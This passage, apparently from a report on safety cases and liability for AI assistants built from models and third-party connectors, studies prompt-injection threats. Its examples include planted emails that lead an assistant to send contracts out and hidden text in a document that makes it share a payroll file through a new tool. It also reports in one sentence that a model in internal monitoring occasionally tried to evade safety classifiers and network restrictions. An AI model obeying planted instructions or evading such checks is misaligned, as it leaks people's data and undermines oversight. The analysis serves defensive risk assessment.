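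Small permitted faults can also accumulate. If ten connectors may each mishandle 1 percent of tasks, almost 10 percent of the tasks that use all ten could go wrong, even though every connector's author meets the agreed limit.

Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of a model's training, because the parts affect one another. But they accept analyses of components within a case for the whole system. A layered case can meet their objection if someone also argues directly that the assembled system is safe, using tests with all the connectors running. In the calendar example, neither connector's author could have made that argument, because neither knew what the other connector did.

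### A short case for the office assistant

The case below concerns one danger in deployment C, an outsider who uses planted instructions to obtain confidential contracts. All its figures are invented. It leaves out leaks by dishonest employees and the assistant's own mistakes, which would need separate claims because tests with planted emails don't measure them.

The top claim is that the chance of any confidential contract reaching an outsider this way over the next six months is below 10 percent. The claim applies to the operating envelope above, with one exact model version and harness and no memory between sessions. The company's mail gateway scans messages to unknown addresses for contract text. The company expects about 50 attacks during the period, based on its mail filter's records.

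| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email is the only way out | 80 attempts to move a fake contract by other routes, such as web addresses, images and shared links | None worked | The testers may have missed a route |
| The assistant rarely obeys a planted instruction | 300 different planted emails, one run each | It tried to send the contract in 24 runs (8%) | Real attackers may be more skilful |
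| Employees reject improper emails | 200 improper drafts, inserted into ordinary work | Employees approved 12 (6%) | Their attention may decline |
| The gateway stops contracts | 100 paraphrased contracts sent to unknown addresses | 25 got through (25%) | Attackers may find a better disguise |

The testers ran each planted email once because the sub-claim is about the average over many attacks, and a new email adds more information about that average than a repeat. They tested the gateway only with paraphrases because an attacker can ask the assistant to reword a contract. A test with exact copies would have overstated how well the gateway works.

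An attack succeeds only if the assistant obeys, the employee approves and the gateway misses the contract. If these events are independent, the chance of success is 0.08 × 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.12 percent per attack. The chance of at least one success in 50 attacks is 1 − 0.9988^50, or about 6 percent, which is below the claimed 10 percent.

Approval is the weakest step because it can get worse without any change to the configuration. Employees who have approved hundreds of harmless drafts may stop reading new ones. The events may also not be independent, since an email that fools the assistant may lead to a draft that convinces an employee. If employees approved 30 percent of these drafts instead of 6 percent, the chance of a leak over six months would rise to about 26 percent. The company should therefore repeat the approval test with the 24 drafts that the assistant wrote, rather than drafts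 invented by testers.

The margin is also small. If all three rates were at the upper end of their 95 percent confidence intervals, the chance would be about 16 percent. That combination is unlikely, but a cautious reviewer could reasonably ask for larger tests or a weaker claim.

The same calculation shows which changes would void the case:

- A new tool that can send or write anything outside the company adds a way out. The whole case fails until testers have examined the tool, even if the other three results still hold.
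- A new model version, thinking setting or system prompt voids the 8 percent figure.
- Turning off approvals raises the success rate to 2 percent per attack, and the chance of a leak over six months to about 64 percent.
- The top claim fails if employees approve more than about 10 percent of improper drafts, or if the company faces more than about 87 attacks. It can check the first with a few test drafts each month and the second in its mail records.

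Changes that don't void the case may still require some new tests, under the retest rules the company has already set.

A safety case shouldn't rest on test results alone. Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they don't crash in tests. Safety engineers first try to remove a danger. If they can't, they make harm less likely or less severe, and whoever owns the risk decides whether to accept what remains.

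For deployment C, the company could remove the assistant's access to the contracts archive and give the legal team a separate search tool without email. The safety case would then rest mainly on inability, and the approval rate would matter much less. If the assistant needs contracts for its daily work, the company could replace the shared key with each employee's own token. This wouldn't change the 6 percent estimate much, but it would limit how many contracts a successful attacker could get.

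### How developers scope their own assurance

Anthropic mostly assesses models. Unless stated otherwise, the evaluations in its system card for Opus 5 used the final version of the model with safeguards. In the card, Anthropic rates the model's overall alignment risk as very low, partly because it had already given Claude Fable 5 that rating, found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and saw no new worrying signs in Opus 5's alignment.

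This conclusion is about the model, but the risk depends partly on the deployment. Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal what they do. The people who connect the tools decide how much access a model has, so an integrator who gives Opus 5 control of a company's payment systems can't simply adopt the "very low" rating.

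Safety also depends on the system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, safety instructions in the system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did when accessed directly without a system prompt. An integrator who writes a different prompt can't assume the same improvement.

Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 in internal use. The model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model responses). A long agent task may take 200 completions, so at a rate of 0.01 percent per completion, up to 2 percent of such tasks could include an attempt. Evaluators need to convert a developer's figure into the unit their own claim uses, such as the share of tasks with an attempt.

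OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports the threshold for systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A stolen contract would normally fall far below that threshold, so even an excellent assessment under this framework could leave an integrator knowing little about the main danger in deployment C.

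The November document defines its stages by how people use the model, and each stage includes many sets of tools. Public release, for example, includes both a customer's chat window and a customer's coding agent. For that stage, 日本時事新聞 lists alignment, classifiers and later investigation as the main protections. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each new stage, but that review can't cover a connector that a customer adds afterwards.

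OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Deployment C is simpler in one respect, because a company can state exactly what its office assistant is for and which tools it needs.

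OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections for dots, which are agents that run continuously, each with its own computer and access to the apps a user connects. Users can set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. This description is closer to what an integrator needs than an assessment of the model alone. To use the check in a safety case, an evaluator would need to know how often it misses a harmful action with the user's own apps connected.

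Cotra observes that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. If so, the model developer's part of a layered safety case mostly doesn't exist yet. For now, an integrator can use a system card to choose a model and decide what to test first, but has to measure the rates in the safety case by testing the model with the tools it will have in deployment.

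### The cost of a case for every deployment

The case for deployment C needed 680 test runs and trials for a single danger. If the case takes one person six weeks, there is about a 75 percent chance, at the rate of change PromptArmor measured, that at least one of C's three connectors will change in that time. A company with dozens of agents could employ a team to write safety cases that are out of date by the time they are finished.

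Some critics also doubt that safety cases are useful. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The researchers recognise the danger from older industries, where "paper safety" means a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They propose starting the case early and collecting evidence throughout the system's life, so that the argument can still influence the design.

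An operating envelope reduces the work of writing safety cases because one case can cover many configurations. If employees may switch any of C's three connectors on or off, one case based on all three can cover all eight combinations, except any that remove a way to report problems.

A company can also write one full case and then short supplements. Anthropic's Risk Reports similarly assess all its models together, and each system card explains how a new model changes that assessment. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip some expensive studies that are unlikely to change the conclusion. A company could write a full case for its first office assistant, then add a page for each department listing the folders, users and expected attacks that differ.

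Reusing a case can hide the total risk. If the legal, sales and purchasing departments each run their own copy of deployment C and each face 50 attacks, every department can correctly claim a 6 percent chance of a leak, but the chance of at least one leak across the company is about 16 percent. Someone has to add up the risk across deployments, even if each one is inside the envelope.

A safety case for a broad set of tools has to hold for the most dangerous configuration in that set, so the writer must either accept a weak claim or impose restrictions that most users don't need. A company will often do better with two or three cases for narrower sets, such as one for assistants that can only read and another for those that can send messages.

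Templates save time in structuring the argument, but Feakins and colleagues warn against turning them into fixed rules, because a safety case should respond to its context. A good template includes the question of which routes lead out of the system and leaves the safety case's author to answer it. A template with "email" already filled in as the answer would have left out the calendar invitation.

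The effort should also match the risk. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On that principle, a page may be enough for deployment A, while C should get the full case. Deployment D, the coding agent, needs a new argument rather than an edited copy of C's, because a back door in the company's software could reach customers even if no email is sent.

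## Who is responsible for the assembled system

A layered safety case records what each party guarantees about its own part of a system, but it doesn't determine who is responsible when the parts cause harm together. This happened when a contract was sent outside the company in a calendar invitation, even though both connectors met their guarantees.

Responsibility here covers both preventing a loss and paying for it, and these duties can fall on different parties. For example, a connector's author may be best placed to prevent a fault, while the company that used the connector has to compensate anyone harmed.

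### The parties

| Party | Controls | Knows best | Can test | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and safeguards that run with the model | How the model behaves with many kinds of tool | The model with tools it builds or obtains | A customer's own connectors and data |
| Integrator | Harness, system prompt, default tools and approval rules | How the parts fit together | The whole system, with test data | The customer's real folders, and the connectors' code |
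| Connector author | The tools' code, descriptions and requested scopes | What each tool does and when it will change | The connector by itself | The other connectors in the session |
| Directory operator | Which connectors appear, and under what label | Complaints and changes across many connectors | Each listed connector, with a test account | Which combinations a customer uses |
| Deployer | Credentials, data, users and added connectors | Which losses would hurt it most | The exact configuration its staff use | The model's training and the connectors' code |
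| User | The request, and each approval | Whether an action is the one they asked for | Very little beyond the result on the screen | Instructions hidden in a document |

One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, builds the applications around it, runs a directory of connectors and writes some of the connectors in it. If the company with deployment C, the office assistant, writes its own server for the contracts archive, it becomes a connector author too.

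Roles can also change easily. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, a person on an individual Pro or Max plan can connect Claude to any public MCP server by entering its address. That person is then both user and deployer, and does part of the integrator's work. On the Team plan, only an organisation's owners can add a connector, so someone with authority makes the decision.

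### The case for and against each party

One argument for holding the integrator responsible is that harm often comes from the combination of components, which nobody earlier in the supply chain sees. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, describe how all the apps connected to a ChatGPT conversation share one context, where an injected instruction can persist across turns. A developer who tests an app on its own never encounters the text that another app has left in that context.

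An integrator that lets customers choose connectors may not see which tools are combined. ChatGPT had 888 apps by May 2026, up from 122 the previous December, and OpenAI can't test every combination. It can still decide what happens by default when a connector gains a tool, and a safe default protects every customer, whatever they have connected. It is therefore reasonable to excuse an integrator for a problem caused by an unusual combination, but harder to excuse an unsafe default.

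Others would give the model developer more of the responsibility. One improvement in how a model treats planted instructions reaches every deployment, and no customer can retrain the model. A developer that never pays for losses from hijacked agents also has less reason to spend money on preventing hijacking. The main difficulty with this view is that a model's safety depends so much on its tools. A single safety promise from Anthropic about Mythos 5 would have been either far too weak for coding or false for the browser. A developer that had to pay for every loss would probably restrict customers to connectors it had approved, which would favor large suppliers over small ones.

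Despite this objection, a developer should share what it knows. Only the developer can report the attack success rate it measured in each setting or warn customers that an older model now answers some of their requests.

A connector's author is the obvious person to answer for a false description, because nobody else knows what the code does. Responsibility is harder to assign when the description is accurate, because someone who writes a file-sharing tool can't tell that one customer keeps salaries in the next folder. Many authors are volunteers who give their code away. If they had to pay for other people's leaks, they would stop publishing it, and the victims would recover little from them. Even a volunteer can manage the much lighter duty of announcing a new tool before releasing it.

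That leaves the deployer, who chooses the data and the permissions and gains most from the work. The people harmed often deal only with the deployer. An employee whose salary leaks knows the employer but has probably never heard of the firm that wrote the file connector. However, the deployer understands the model and the code least, and a firm of five people can't run the 680 trials that the safety case for C required. But even a firm that small can decide that its sales team's assistant doesn't need to open payroll files, and no supplier can decide that for it.

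The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Suppose a connector has 2,000 business customers and each spends three hours discovering and assessing a new tool, for a total of 6,000 hours. The connector's author might spend ten hours writing an accurate notice, and the directory operator a few more checking it. Even if the notice only halves each customer's work, it saves 3,000 hours. By contrast, only the company can close the payroll folder, and it can do so in minutes. Calabresi's test therefore favours dividing responsibility by type of fault over making one party responsible for everything.

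### What the connector directories check

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules against the attacks that malicious servers use. Under Anthropic's directory policy, a tool's description must precisely match what the tool does. It may not contain hidden instructions, make Claude call other software that the user didn't ask for, or direct Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain similar rules and also prohibit a general-purpose tool that runs operations the author hasn't listed individually, because reviewers couldn't examine them. (A plugin is OpenAI's package for connectors and related instructions.)

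OpenAI also requires authors to fill in three of the protocol's optional hints about what a tool does, but warns that these don't replace checking permissions or having a person confirm irreversible actions. A deployer should therefore restrict the credential the tool uses, even if the hints are correct.

A listing shows less than many customers may assume. When an author submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. People later review some connectors more closely, testing whether each tool works, and these connectors then carry a "Verified" checkmark. Anthropic states that this review is not a security audit. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", while the current version refers to quality and compatibility.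 A company that approved a connector based on the older wording should reassess it.

The label doesn't limit what a connector can reach, either. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as those of any other connector with the same permissions. If an owner adds a connector by hand and its address is on a domain that matches a directory listing, Anthropic shows it under the listed service's name and branding instead of the "Custom" label.

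Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to review connectors after listing them, but neither promises to. Anthropic's policy refers to initial and ongoing reviews, but its directory terms don't oblige it to monitor the software. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) also allow reviews at any time but don't require any. So a connector's continued presence in a directory is poor evidence that anyone has examined it recently.

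Authors also have continuing duties. Anthropic requires them to maintain a way of receiving reports of security flaws and to investigate those reports with reasonable care. OpenAI requires them to give prompt notice when they discover a flaw or a breach. Neither company's rules require authors to test a connector alongside the others a customer might use.

The two companies differ more on later changes. Anthropic warns that a connector's developer controls its tools and can change them at any time. If a provider changes the address in its directory listing, existing connections keep using the old one until someone removes and re-adds the connector, which at least prevents the provider from moving those connections unnoticed.

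For custom servers in a company's workspace, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. New actions stay off until an administrator fetches the latest list and enables them, and changes to existing actions appear beside the old text. Without this feature, a careful company would have to build a similar comparison of tool lists itself.

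The frozen list has two weaknesses. If a server changes so much that it no longer matches the approved copy, calls may fail, but ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator. An impatient administrator may then enable everything at once to get the connector working. The list also misses new code behind an unchanged description, as any comparison of tool lists would.

### How contracts distribute the loss

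OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers solely responsible for the actions they take using apps, which they use at their own risk. Under the terms, OpenAI is not responsible for data after an app passes it to someone else's service. The terms also say that third-party apps are not "developed or verified by OpenAI", although OpenAI's help pages say that it reviews apps in its approved registry before customers can use them. Both statements can be true if the review is a basic screening, but a customer who read only the help pages might expect more protection.

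For dots, OpenAI's continuously running agents, the customer is responsible for what the agent does and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That standard is sensible for a single payment but much harder to apply to an agent that works through the night, because people use such an agent so that they don't have to watch it. A court would have to decide whether good limits set in advance count as appropriate oversight.

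Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual users are responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf and use outside integrations at their own risk. The terms cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have a separate commercial contract instead.

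Under both companies' terms, a connector author must also indemnify the directory operator (pay its costs and damages) if a third party brings a claim over the connector. These agreements don't extend that protection to a company that loses its data. To recover anything from the author, the company needs its own contract with the author or a claim under general law.

OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but excludes output that the customer used in combination with products or services from other providers. The indemnity doesn't concern leaks, but the exclusion is relevant to integrators because their business is combining models with other people's tools.

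Data protection has a similar gap. Under the App Developer Terms, neither OpenAI nor the app's author processes personal data on behalf of the other. If deployment C sends employees' details to an outside app, the company can't assume that its agreement with OpenAI also binds the app's author.

The same companies supply controls that make the customer's share of the work easier. OpenAI records every app call for its enterprise customers and lets people choose settings ranging from "Always ask" to allowing all actions in some apps. Its optional lockdown mode limits or turns off live web access and live connectors. Anthropic logs the inputs and results of tool calls. After a leak, such logs may be the only way to tell which tool sent the data, so a deployer should check beforehand how long the supplier keeps them and who can read them.

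### Guidance from governments and other bodies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start and to define when a person must approve an action. Under the framework, people remain accountable for what the agent does, and users need enough training to fulfil their share of that responsibility.

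The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is older and more general, but it recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitor those risks regularly, and prepare for a supplier's failure. For deployment C, that would include a plan for when the company has to disconnect its file connector within minutes.

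The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) recommends matching the strength of evaluation and oversight to an agent's autonomy, authority and setting. By that standard, deployment B, which has read-only file search, needs much less oversight than deployment C.

All three documents are voluntary. They are most useful to a deployer organising its own work, and offer much less guidance on which supplier should pay when several contributed to a loss. They may still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look at what respected guidance recommended at the time.

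### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. What this report calls the integrator is usually the provider. A company that assembles an assistant for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

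The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, evaluates workers or serves as a safety component in certain products. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and have the system assessed for conformity with the law. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

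An assistant that answers email and finds files is not normally high-risk. Its purpose can change, though. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

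If the personnel department uses deployment C to rank job applicants, the company may take on the provider's duties by the third route, even though nobody has written any code.

Adding a tool could lead to the second route. The Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the provider of a recruitment assistant had assessed it with a calendar connector, switching that connector on would be a planned change. Adding a connector that lets the assistant reject applicants by email might not be. An operating envelope records which changes the provider planned for, so it has a legal use as well as a technical one.

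The definition is harder to apply if a connector's author adds the tool remotely. Article 25 refers to whoever makes the modification, which could be the author, the integrator whose harness accepted the tool, or the deployer who left automatic updates on. The text doesn't make clear which.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, clarified the original provider's duties to the new one. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate closely, including by supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Evaluators most need the last two from a supplier, because known failures show them where to start and access lets them check those failures.

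One large exception is that the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator can easily add such a statement to its documentation. The exception is fair to a firm that built an email assistant and never intended it for recruitment, but a buyer with recruitment in mind should check the documentation for such a statement before buying.

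Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies its models, tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This rule covers suppliers of commercial connectors. It exempts tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. Someone who builds a high-risk system on an open-source MCP server will therefore have to do the checking that a commercial supplier would have had to help with.

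The EU has also postponed these duties. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for products covered by Annex I. The law firm Steptoe reports that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 25 and 26 are in Section 3, so as of December 2026 the rules on the value chain do not yet apply.

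The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the AI Act, because duties already in force still apply. One of these, Article 53, requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build the models into their own systems enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. It doesn't require the developer to test a customer's connectors.

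The new regulation also affects who supervises an assistant. The EU's AI Office has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same group of companies as the developer. National authorities supervise other providers. If Anthropic supplied deployment C, the AI Office would normally supervise Anthropic as its provider. If an independent software firm built the same assistant on the same model, a national authority would supervise that firm. In either case, if an unrelated company used the assistant, its national authority would supervise it. An investigation of one leak could involve one authority for the model and another for the assembled system.

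### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt it into national law by that date. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

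Three of its rules are relevant to assembled systems. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. And if a defect came from a software update under the maker's control, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the product was sound when sold.

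That control extends to other parties' components when the maker authorises or consents to their connection. Under the directive's recitals, a maker does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a particular brand. An integrator therefore does not accept responsibility for every MCP server just because its assistant supports MCP. If it ships the assistant with a particular file connector switched on, it has a much weaker case for denying responsibility for that connector. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, such as when the integrator displays a directory and the customer chooses from it.

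Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive largely excludes property and data used for professional purposes. If deployment D, the coding agent, puts a back door into the company's photo app and an attacker uses it to erase a customer's family pictures, the customer may have a claim. The company whose contracts leaked through deployment C has no claim under the directive, because it is not a natural person.

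The directive also does not settle many cases in which the claimant has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025, so liability in these cases still depends on each country's law.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. All three concentrate on the companies that develop them.

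California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

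New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These duties barely apply to a system that someone else assembles. Connecting an email tool to a model doesn't make an integrator a frontier developer, since the definition depends on training. The developer might have to report a cyberattack in which a customer's agent caused a billion dollars of damage, but if the same agent forwarded a contract or a salary list, the loss would normally be far too small to require a report. An audit in Illinois could examine whether a developer follows its own safety framework without giving the deployer of C any information about its file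 connector.

California's AB 316, a shorter law also in force since January 2026, may matter more to integrators and deployers. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the loss.

### What courts have decided

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The case was a small claim and the decision binds no other court, but the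 reasoning would apply easily to an assistant that sends email in a company's name.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that screening software supplied by Workday discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who performs a task on another's behalf. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. If the theory holds, a firm that supplies an AI assistant to do part of an employer's job could face claims from people who have no contract with it.

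The harder question for deployment C is how to divide a loss among a model developer, an integrator and a connector author, and neither case required the court to answer it.

### A payroll leak

Suppose the following happens to the company.

1. In March, it approves a file connector with two tools, one for searching and one for reading. The connector doesn't state which permission scopes it needs. In that case, Anthropic explains, Claude requests the scopes that the service's authorization server publishes, which may be broader than necessary. The company's assistant works the same way, so its access token also permits sharing.
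2. In May, the supplier adds a tool that shares a file with an outside person. The description is accurate. Employees see no new consent screen, because their tokens already cover sharing, and the harness turns on new tools automatically.
3. In June, a payroll clerk asks the assistant to summarise a document from a pension adviser. Text hidden in the document instructs the assistant to find the latest payroll file and share it with a certain address. The assistant does so, and an attacker downloads the salaries and bank details of 300 employees.

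The clerk had to approve outgoing emails, but the file service sent the link itself, so no approval prompt appeared. The company's safety case excluded the payroll folder, but nobody had enforced the exclusion, and the clerk's account could open the folder.

| Party | What it could have done | Would it have prevented this leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions more reliably | Perhaps, but no training makes success impossible |
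| Integrator | Keep new tools off until someone approves them | Yes, unless the company approved the tool |
| Integrator | Require approval for every tool that sends data out | Probably, if the clerk read the prompt |
| Connector author | State narrow scopes, with a separate one for sharing | Yes, until someone granted the extra scope |
| Directory operator | Flag the new write tool to customers | Only if the company acted on the warning |
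| Deployer | Block the assistant from the payroll folder | Yes, for this file |
| Deployer | Compare the tool list with the approved one | Yes, if it blocked tools that didn't match |
| User | Refuse the request | No, since the clerk saw neither the instruction nor a prompt |

The integrator and the deployer made the worst mistakes. Each could have taken an easy measure that would have worked whatever the model did. The integrator's default is arguably the more serious fault, because it exposed every customer with the same connector. The deployer left its payroll folder open, which affected only its own staff, but it had already identified that exact danger in writing.

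The connector author is less at fault than one might expect, because the new tool did what its description said and so didn't break the directory rules on accurate descriptions. But the author could have done more to limit the scopes. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises connector authors to request only the access they need and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. An author who follows that advice would expect someone to misuse a sharing tool eventually.

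In a workspace that used OpenAI's frozen tool list, the attack would have stopped at the second step because the sharing tool would have stayed off until an administrator enabled it. This helps a claimant show that the integrator's default was careless, since it is harder to argue that blocking new tools by default was impractical when a large competitor does it. The competitor's practice doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because a reasonable integrator might have relied on other protections.

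If the company is in the EU, its employees would probably turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer decides why and how to process payroll data, which makes it the "controller". It normally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the leak, and it must tell the employees if the risk to them is high. Employees can claim compensation for financial loss and distress.

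In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a comparable leak, in which hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. It also held that a person's fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage. The company would therefore have to explain why the assistant could open a folder that its safety case had excluded. Its test results would help only if they covered the configuration in use in June, but they stopped matching the deployed configuration in May.

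The AI Act would add little, because the assistant is not high-risk and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The new product liability rules would not help most of the employees either, even if the leak happened after 9 December, because the attacker copied the data without destroying it and the directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone. In the United States, the company would have to follow state data breach notification laws, and the employees might sue for negligence. State laws on frontier models would not apply to a loss of this size.

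After paying its employees, the company could try to recover money from its suppliers, but the law is least settled on these claims. The company might argue that the integrator's default made the product unsafe. The integrator could answer that the contract left the choice of connectors to the customer. Courts don't always enforce such a clause, but they are more willing to enforce one between businesses than against a consumer.

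The connector author's position under the GDPR is also uncertain. If the author handles files only on the company's instructions, it is a "processor" and shares some legal duties with the company. If it also uses the data for its own purposes, it may itself be a controller. The employees might never find out which role the author had, and the company can't rely on its agreement with the model developer to settle this.

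It is also unclear whether the company consented to the sharing tool. It granted a token that allowed sharing, which suggests consent, but the connector it approved could only search and read, which suggests otherwise. A judge could reasonably find either fact more important, and the outcome might depend on what the approval form said.

The company can settle some of this in its contracts before an incident. The integrator could agree to keep new tools off by default and to provide logs within a day of a suspected leak. The connector author could agree to give 30 days' notice of any tool that writes or sends, and to accept liability, up to a stated amount, for a false description. The list in Article 25(4) of the AI Act (information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance) is a reasonable starting point even for a system that isn't high-risk. An author who gives a connector away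 will probably refuse to sign anything, and the company then has to decide whether it can do that author's checks itself.
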